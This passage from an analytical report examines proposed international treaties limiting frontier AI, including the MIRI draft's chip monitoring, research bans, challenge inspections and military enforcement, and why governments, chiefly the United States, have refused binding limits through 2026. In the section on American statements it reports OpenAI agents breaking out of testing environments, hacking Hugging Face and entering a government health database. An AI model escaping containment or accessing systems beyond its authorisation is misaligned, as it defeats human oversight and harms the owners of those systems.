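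Once chips were in declared facilities, members would accept continuous checks on how they were used. These could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared computations. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such plans and finds on-site inspectors in seven, challenge inspections in six, and approval before training in four. It assesses only technical feasibility and deliberately leaves out friction over sovereignty.

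The MIRI draft also allows remote switches that would let the council disable chips. This goes beyond inspection, because the council could stop a country's AI computing without that country's help. The United States or China could veto use of the switches against itself, but no other member could.

### Research

The research clause would intrude most on domestic life. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into controlled and banned research. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research, and each would need a national agency with power to punish offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations. The draft also suggests monitoring where people who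 once worked in these fields live and work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for no government. This doctrine is contested. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates free speech. An AI treaty would extend the doctrine to a much larger and more open field.

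Scher and colleagues defend the research ban by citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years (10,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 123). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones, and finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become unmanageable. The research ban therefore reduces the searches that states would have to accept. A government could choose between the ban and the extra searches, but without either, the training limits would become unenforceable within a few years.

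Delay also increases how much sovereignty states would have to give up. The draft mostly controls training and allows companies to keep running existing models, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. AI systems have become far more capable since. If running a model is itself dangerous, inspectors have to examine what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues agree would be more invasive.

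### Inspections and intelligence

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most twenty such inspections a year, by inspectors acceptable to both the host and the requesting state. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, except for its voting rule. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI inspection would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory.

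This veto would make the clause easier for the two to accept, but it would remove the check that each would most want on the other. The draft relies on their intelligence agencies instead. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, and to offer asylum to informants who report violations. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered.

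That last duty removes the main advantage of an international inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman argued that such a body can protect secrets by telling rivals only whether a state complies. Under the sister draft, the international agency would keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A majority of the council could order an inspection. The sister draft would take more formal authority from the great powers but probably expose fewer of their secrets to each other.

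AI inspectors would also need more discretion than chemical weapons inspectors. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, points out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors must therefore judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which is harder than identifying a substance. People who can do this are expensive. Senior engineers in frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors. An agency might therefore have to borrow staff from companies or governments, whose motives other members would have reason to doubt.

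### Force and withdrawal

If a member had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, it could take what the draft calls protective actions. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first. The member could then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Other members would agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

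A state that joined would thus promise in advance not to respond to some attacks on its own territory. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. In 1946 Baruch wanted no state to be able to veto its own punishment. The MIRI draft would give two states that veto and let any member punish the rest without a prior vote.

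These clauses weaken Hathaway's argument that a treaty binds only states that consent. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and face the same threat of attack. They would keep their legal right to defend themselves, but the coalition's members would have agreed to disregard it.

Her other point, that a state can usually leave, is also weak here. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. Withdrawal would restore the state's legal freedom but not the means to use it. Scher and colleagues include these barriers because one country's departure could set off a race. That is a good reason, but the barriers make the sovereignty cost nearly permanent.

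### A narrower treaty and an agency

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes much narrower binding rules, covering only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Shared testing methods and incident reports would be voluntary, and governments would keep full discretion over everything else, including content rules, data and industrial policy. The proposal is modeled on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country.

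The binding rules would apply to systems trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. This threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the one in MIRI's ban. A UN scientific panel would review it regularly, and the plan includes no inspectorate. States would give up little beyond the right to allow the most dangerous projects. In return for the limits, leading countries would share computing power with others and help them adapt open models. The leading countries would spend money and lose some of their lead but give up hardly any authority.

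Stauffacher's proposal is weak on assurance because it defines the systems more clearly than the duties of the people who build them, and it gives rivals no agreed way to check each other's compliance. Its binding part also includes misuse for military harm, which the AI convention's drafters declined to cover, so even a short text might meet strong resistance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National regulators would keep their powers, and the agency would align their standards and monitor compliance. The agency would begin with remote checks that do not reveal the content of a computation, before any visits. Inspectors might eventually enter the largest data centres, perhaps only to check whether randomly chosen chips still had working monitoring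 equipment. The IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement.

A second agreement would enforce the arrangement by withholding the most advanced chips from states whose rules the agency had not certified. States would transfer little formal authority, but those that import their chips would have little real choice about it. Belfield expects the first members to be American allies, not China, partly because of fears of espionage. That would lower the sovereignty cost for Washington and leave its main rival unrestrained.

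*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the IAEA's nuclear oversight with a clear division of work, in which the agency verifies and national authorities regulate and guard their own facilities. But the agreement that allows the IAEA's most intrusive inspections is voluntary, so the states that cause the most concern can decline it.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much authority they delegate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* describes an agency that would collect evidence and support common standards without licensing every model.

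### How the proposals compare

The table places the proposals on Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, alongside a plain declaration. The scoring is this report's own.

| Proposal | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Low | Low | Low |
| Stauffacher's binding core | High | Moderate | Low |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, rising if inspections begin |
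| MIRI draft, for the United States and China | High | High | Moderate |
| MIRI draft, for other members | High | High | High |

Belfield's plan gets a middling score for obligation because it starts with voluntary cooperation between regulators and becomes binding later. Scher and colleagues would also delay binding limits. The United States and China would first issue a declaration promising, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would then exchange information confidentially before agreeing to binding limits.

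The scale probably understates what the MIRI draft would take from the United States and China. It counts only power given to a third party, and American negotiators would worry far more about a Chinese inspector in a California data centre than about an international civil servant.

### Ways to lower the cost

A government could insist on national inspectors, as Belfield's early stages allow, so that its secrets would stay in the country and its own law would govern every visit. But other states would depend on the honesty of the government they were trying to check. Scher and colleagues expect that Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scholefield and colleagues' network of institutes is a compromise, because national bodies would do the work but would answer partly to one another.

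A high training-compute threshold would exempt most companies and countries from the treaty's duties. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice determines whether a treaty affects thousands of developers or a handful. A high threshold also leaves dangerous systems uncovered as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take only about 10²⁶ in two years. Regularly revising the threshold would solve this, but whoever revises it would gain the power to widen the treaty's scope.

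Managed access, which the chemical inspections already use, could protect data centres too. The MIRI draft would let intelligence and military sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. But a government would be most likely to hide a secret project at those sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that treaty proposals rely on on-chip metering and privacy-preserving checks that do not yet exist at the standard the proposals need. Until they do, a state that wants less intrusive inspections has to accept less certainty about its rivals.

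A sunset clause limits how long states give up sovereignty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats preserving sovereignty as one test of how such an agreement should end, because governments' views of AI risk may change quickly. An agreement with a fixed term needs no outside body to decide when the danger has passed. But developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. This restores some protection, but it gives the organisation a decision that the time limit had left to governments.

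Finke also proposes four months' notice of withdrawal instead of MIRI's twelve. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could leave in time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A shorter period helps a state that fears being overtaken, but it gives the remaining members less time to react.

### What refusing a treaty would cost

Advocates of limits reject the assumption behind all of these calculations, that states would keep their present authority without a treaty. Stauffacher argues that agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development hardly constrains any one country. In Krasner's terms, a government that refuses a treaty keeps foreigners out of its institutions but may lose control over what crosses its borders.

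Some of that loss is already visible. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf during fighting in June 2026, which disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries outside the conflict. The disruption is evidence of dependence on foreign computing, though, and a limit on training would not have prevented it.

Scher and colleagues think that uncontrolled superintelligence could disempower every government at once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a different danger, that a state could use advanced AI to "trample" other countries, which it calls a major violation of their sovereignty. If either danger is real, a state that refuses limits avoids a known loss of authority but risks a much greater one.

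Whether joining a treaty is the better choice depends on how much the treaty reduces the danger. Suppose joining would certainly take 5 units of authority from a state, and uncontrolled AI would take 100. A treaty that lowered the chance of uncontrolled AI from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would save the state 8 units on average, so joining would be worthwhile. If cheating meant the chance fell only to 7 per cent, the treaty would save 3 units on average, less than the 5 the state gave up to join. A high risk is therefore not enough to justify joining, and concessions that make a treaty easier to sign may also reduce its benefit.

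Beliefs about the danger also matter. Finke suggests that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Of the two AI dangers, loss of control would harm the country that built the system along with everyone else, but domination by a rival threatens the countries that expect to fall behind. A government that expects to lead may see the prospect of dominating others as a reason to refuse limits.

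A leading state could try to reassure the others without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. The sovereignty cost would be very low, since the United States would make the rule and could change it. But the paper acknowledges that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. Other governments also could not be sure, without some form of inspection, that the models in use had been trained on the published document.

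## Why governments have refused binding limits on frontier AI

No government has refused to sign a binding limit on frontier AI, because nobody has yet put one forward for signature. Governments have turned down milder measures, such as non-binding statements and proposals for an international agency, and the United States has rejected the idea of global rules. The evidence of their motives comes mostly from speeches and lists of signatories. Both are easy to misread, because a government may give a better-sounding reason than its real one, and a signature may be missing for a mundane reason.

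### From Bletchley to the Paris summit

The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. The Chinese delegate compared AI without controls to a "runaway horse", while the American delegate objected to governments using AI for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England.

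The Biden administration actively sponsored international texts on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, James Kariuki, thanked Washington for leading the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members joined by consensus in 2024. A summit in Seoul that May produced another declaration and a set of voluntary safety promises by companies. None of these texts legally bound a government or gave an outside body power over one.

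At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty governments, including China and India, signed a closing statement on open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that Washington would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The statement created no duties, so neither government can have been protecting much legal authority, though Washington was worried about regulation that might follow.

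### American statements since 2025

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States also argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records that Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism".

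He repeated the rejection at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where he objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In June Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told a meeting of American partners in Washington that they must dispel "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has proposed. At the same meeting, the State Department launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity supported by more than 20 countries (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

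On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July OpenAI agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Kratsios answered that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

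Some American companies were asking for nearly the opposite. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia called the fears overblown. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump dismissed the existential threat as a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

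### What other governments have signed

Three non-binding texts allow a rough comparison. The first column refers to the closing statement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in 2025. The September 2026 text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal by heads of government. The November text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

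| Government | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Not listed | Not listed |
| China | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| India | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Britain | Refused | Not listed | Signed |
| France | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
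| European Union | Signed | Signed by the Commission's president | Not listed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Call for Control had signatories from twenty countries, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. It urged companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. It also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Roytburg says the leaders urged binding safety measures, which goes a little further than the wording about the institution.

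Few of the twenty countries have a company near the frontier. Iceland, Kenya and Moldova would give up almost nothing by accepting limits on the largest models, and they would gain some restraint from the countries that build them. Turkey's foreign minister signed a text that favours verification, although earlier that month, in the autonomous weapons talks, Turkish diplomats had rejected any duty to share source code. Turkey exports armed drones but does not build frontier models, so Bradley and Kelley's account would predict both positions.

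The EU already regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, so a similar international rule would change little at home. Britain's position has changed. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" but that the way forward was resilience, meaning that societies should learn to use AI safely, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The declaration that Britain signed fourteen months later covers cyber attacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and loss of control. These are close to the security matters that Britain had found missing in 2025, so its earlier refusal was probably about content rather than authority.

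India co-chaired the 2025 summit and hosted the next one, but its leaders are on neither of the 2026 lists. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, because the September call stayed open for later endorsement. China is more forthcoming in its statements. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, as Völkerrechtsblog noted, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. President Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control.

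Many poorer countries want rules mainly to restrain foreign companies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that the world needed a governance framework because a few countries and firms held immense power over the rest. Panama asked for an international regulatory framework covering both the development and the deployment of AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, was more cautious. He said it was unrealistic to try to reverse technological progress, and that countries should compete for national interest while cooperating for humanity's benefit.

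### AI sovereignty and sovereignty costs

When governments speak of sovereignty in this debate, they often mean AI sovereignty, a state's capacity to build or control its own AI. That capacity can rise or fall independently of sovereignty costs.

| Situation | AI sovereignty | Sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|
| A country rents all its computing from a foreign company | Low | None, since no agreement limits its policy |
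| A foreign government cuts off its access to models or chips | Falls further | None, since it had promised nothing |
| It builds its own models and admits foreign inspectors by treaty | High | High |
| It has no AI industry and joins a treaty capping training runs | Low, and the cap may keep it low | Small at first |

The UN secretary-general's reports describe an "irreducible minimum" of AI that every country should have, including its own computing, data and models. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, attacked the pursuit of AI sovereignty in June 2026. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) argues that forty governments would each fund a national champion to copy the same things, in markets too small for even one of them. Helberg prefers "innovation sovereignty", meaning "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not". His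 example is 5G. The United States had no national maker of the radios at the core of the network, so its companies bought equipment from trusted allies and built the cloud services and software that run on top.

This is a reasonable argument about wasted money, but it doesn't address treaties. It also suits a country that already leads in software better than one that would be buying everything. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and one per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Helberg published his essay on 23 June, eleven days after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A foreign government that depended on American AI could reasonably have concluded the opposite.

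Algeria also treated a treaty as a source of sovereignty. Its minister suggested that the UN convention against cybercrime, whose negotiation his country had led, could give states a legal basis for control over their data. In Krasner's terms, he was concerned with control over what crosses the border, while Trump's complaint about a globalist scheme was about outsiders interfering in domestic decisions. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised the possibility that countries might cede their sovereignty to AI companies or to the models they deploy.

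Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, a middle power that hopes to train its own large models would lose both the legal right to do so and the capacity it planned to build. It may therefore object more to a training cap than its current industry would suggest. A narrower treaty that shared computing power in return for limits, as Stauffacher proposes, might give it more AI capacity even though it would give up some authority.

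### Limits at home and refusal abroad

If sovereignty costs explain a refusal, the government should be willing to impose on itself the limits it will not accept from others. The US government came fairly close to this in 2026. The Commerce Department's order in June kept the two Anthropic models off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request, and in October an analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that by early September the White House had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release.

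On 29 September, a week after Trump's speech at the UN, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with him called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had already boasted that his administration had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, so he was not arguing that nobody should control them.

The measures the United States has taken at home differ from the limits that others have asked for. It has not capped the size of training runs, and Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the industry's growth. Its review of models before release is closer to the testing in the Call for Control, but the review is secret and the government can change it at will. Politics may also explain some of the pressure on Anthropic, since the Pentagon had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk and Trump singled out Amodei by name. The evidence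 supports the narrower claim that Washington accepts government control of frontier AI when it holds the power itself.

### Objections to outside bodies

American officials have openly opposed delegating authority to international bodies. Kratsios objected to "centralized control", Landau to global governance in international organisations, and Trump to a globalist scheme. The theory of sovereignty costs predicts these objections to a treaty with inspectors, but no such treaty was on offer.

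No such treaty was on offer, and some American objections extended beyond international bodies to other countries' own regulation. At the G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, the United States wanted other countries to hold off on AI regulation. Curi quotes a White House official as saying that it would press them "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development". A French or Brazilian regulator takes no authority from the United States, so a government worried only about its own authority would leave such decisions to other countries. A year earlier, the United States had said that countries should control their own AI policies.

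The G20 campaign is better evidence of commercial interest than of sovereignty costs. The United States may regard foreign regulation as a way of governing American companies from abroad, as Vance implied in Paris, but a state that regulates companies selling in its own market is making ordinary use of its sovereignty, and the United States does the same.

### Texts that cost little authority

A government that dislikes a commitment can be expected to ask first for a softer or narrower one. Softer texts already existed, but the United States joined none of the three compared earlier. One of them, the Paris Declaration of November 2026, leaves nearly all authority with governments. Companies promise to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and to keep the means to shut down their models. Governments promise to share information about serious incidents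 and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results. On any new mechanism for cooperation, they agree only to explore "whether" it would help and what it might cover.

If legal authority were the main obstacle, Washington should have been able to sign this. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, alongside nine governments.

Kratsios's warning about "drift" is the best answer to this objection. A state may refuse a harmless text because it expects a binding one to follow, and the Call for Control openly anticipated a new institution. Agreements do sometimes grow in this way, as the ozone convention did. But a state can guard against this without refusing the text. Turkey accepted the September report on autonomous weapons while stating on record that the text created no new duties. Washington could have signed the Paris Declaration with a similar statement rejecting any international regulator.

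American officials also support some non-binding texts, since they wrote the Declaration on AI Opportunity and recruited supporters for it. It takes as little authority from a state as the Paris declaration does, but American officials use it to ask governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", while the Paris declaration is about risk.

One agreement does follow the expected path towards narrower commitments. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after Xi's visit in September, China and the United States said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI planned for November. The White House announced the channel as a "bilateral communication channel" (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). It involves no third party and sets no limits, and each side decides what to tell the other.

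### What the restraint of others is worth

One would expect governments to accept sovereignty costs when they gain enough from other countries' restraint. This expectation cannot be tested directly until someone offers the United States a limit that also binds China. The indirect evidence is that the United States places little value on the restraint that most other countries could promise.

Before the events of 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht explained in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* why the United States would refuse binding limits. Most frontier models are American, and the United States controls much of the supply of AI chips. American politicians who wanted to change how companies develop or deploy AI could mostly do it through their own institutions. The United States might want its allies to provide factories, military bases or help with export controls, but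 it does not want them to do more about AI. On this account, a treaty with Europe would bring the United States almost no benefit, so it would refuse even if the sovereignty cost were very small. An outside observer could not distinguish that refusal from one caused by a high sovereignty cost.

China is the exception, because its restraint would be worth a good deal, and it is also the country with which Washington agreed the incident channel. This is weak evidence for the cost-benefit account, because a hotline commits the two governments to so little that they would probably have agreed to it even if they had been much more sensitive about sovereignty.

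### Rival explanations

Four other motives could explain the American refusals. In the table, "yes" means the motive would give the United States a reason to take the action, "no" means it would give none, and "against" means it would give a reason not to. The entries are judgements, and some are close calls.

| American action | Sovereignty costs | Race with China | Commercial interest | Distrust of the UN | Doubt about the risk |
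|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the 2025 Paris statement | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawing Anthropic's models | No | Possibly | Against | No | Against |
| Pressing G20 members not to create regulators | Against | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejecting UN oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreeing the incident channel with China | No | No | No | No | Against |
| Staying out of the 2026 Paris Declaration | No | No | Possibly | No | Yes |

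Distrust of the UN, which resembles American hostility to the World Health Organization, makes the speeches more heated but explains few of the decisions. Neither Paris text came from the UN or gave it any power.

The race with China is harder to judge as a reason for refusing limits. Trump promised at the UN that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). A country in a race has good reason to refuse to slow down alone, but less reason to refuse a limit that also binds its rival, unless it expects to win or thinks the rival will cheat. Both may be true of the United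 States, and a cap at equal levels would hurt the leader more than the country behind it. Still, the race does not explain why Washington declined to endorse statements that would not have slowed anyone.

Commercial interest explains more of the record. Foreign leaders and their aides told Zeff and colleagues that Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives American stock gains and growth. But companies do not uniformly support the refusal. A developer may welcome a rule that also binds its competitors, and three large American developers signed the November declaration. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would lose sales if they trained less, which may be one reason its chief executive was less alarmed. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows that the administration will sometimes impose heavy costs on an American developer.

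Doubt about the risk can also explain many refusals. Officials who believe that catastrophic AI risk is a fixation or a hoax see no value in a text devoted to preventing it, however little authority it takes from them. That would explain why the same government could write one non-binding declaration and ignore another, and why it broke so sharply with the Biden administration, which faced the same legal costs and signed.

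However, a government that thought AI harmless would not withdraw models, review new ones before release or agree an incident channel with Beijing. The administration seems to take hacking and other near-term security threats seriously but dismiss the larger warnings. If so, it refuses international limits mainly because it expects an agreement to achieve little and wants to keep foreign markets open to American companies. Sovereignty costs help explain why it preferred domestic and bilateral measures for the threats it takes seriously. These costs would probably matter far more if Washington came to believe the larger warnings, because a treaty strong enough to help would need the inspections described in the MIRI draft.

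### Whether China has passed a test

China supports UN oversight in general, which does not require it to give up any sovereignty. Nobody has asked it to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, declare its chips or stop a training run. Its position is therefore less opposed to the American one than it looks, although *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump unfavourably even with Xi.

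American hostility makes the offer even safer for China. Suppose that real inspections would do China 30 units of harm and 20 of good, a net loss of 10, while making the offer earns it 2 units of goodwill. If Beijing puts the chance of American acceptance at 5 per cent, the offer is worth 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. It remains worth making until the chance reaches 20 per cent. A government can therefore gain by proposing an agreement it doesn't want, as long as another government is likely enough to refuse. Historians suspect that both the United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1946.

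China might still be sincere. It is behind the United States in frontier models, so it could gain from a limit on the leader. An institution based in China or under strong Chinese influence would also bring Beijing prestige, even if it had few powers.

The Call for Control asked UN members only to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could enable verification. This is close to what China says it wants, but China did not endorse it. China may have disliked joining a text that Western leaders had drafted, or may not have wanted to embarrass Trump in the week of Xi's visit, so its absence does not prove bad faith. A better test would be whether China would accept a particular check at home, such as a register of its large chip clusters, if the United States did the same. If China refused while still praising UN oversight, its objection would be to inspection, probably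 because of sovereignty costs or military secrecy.

### The case for law and the case against waiting for it

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that, given the warnings from company leaders, international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, has described one way to proceed when governments are deadlocked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he helped form a group of experts that issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

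This method needs no government's consent at the start, so sovereignty objections cannot stop it. It should work best where existing law already applies, such as when an AI agent breaks into another country's health database. It can do much less about the size of training runs, which no existing treaty limits. States can also reject the statements if they dislike their likely consequences, as Turkey did in advance when it denied that the autonomous weapons text reflected customary law.

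Leicht thinks that none of the major powers has much incentive to agree to terms acceptable to the others. In his view, proposals for preventive treaties wrongly assume that these powers want an agreement and need only a clever enough design. The United States lacks interest, and he thinks it would also suspect any country that followed a Chinese-led process. Middle powers that depend on American chips and models would not risk its displeasure. Verification would require showing outsiders confidential model weights and training processes, or at least revealing facts such as the amount of computing used. He accepts that researchers have made such checks more feasible, but doubts that suspicious governments would trust them.

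Governments also change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate agreements. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed when heads of government realised how much was at stake. They did not trust compromises that junior officials had made under different priorities. He expects the same problem with any treaty that takes years to draft.

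Leicht's alternative is to prepare for agreements that follow a shock. The naval powers stopped their arms race in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was narrow and came long after the danger was obvious, and it still won Chinese and Russian support. He therefore wants short, modular proposals ready for leaders to adopt in a crisis, because elaborate institutions take too long to build.

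The events of 2026 partly support him. After AI agents had hacked outside systems, the United States and China agreed on a single narrow measure for incidents, and neither joined the middle powers' broader appeal. He was less accurate about the middle powers, which he thought knew and cared less about AI than the governments they wanted to restrain. The Center on International Cooperation found that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022.

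Waiting for a shock is a weak strategy if the shock is the disaster that a treaty was supposed to prevent. Leicht also treats incentives as more fixed than they are. A treaty can change them, for example by offering computing power to states that accept limits. But he is right that lower sovereignty costs alone would not persuade a government that sees no benefit in joining.

### Changes by December 2026

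Trump's language softened somewhat in the autumn. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The way he described AI's risks changed more than his position on regulation, and he did not endorse any international limit.

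Domestic controls went further. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These measures are voluntary and do not make the companies accountable to anyone abroad.

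The auditors could nevertheless make a later agreement easier to accept. Much of the objection to inspection concerns secrets, and a company that has already opened its training records to an outside auditor has less reason to resist inspection. Washington could then share an auditor's findings with other governments without admitting foreign inspectors. China would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company, so a limit binding both countries would still need some check that both governments accepted.
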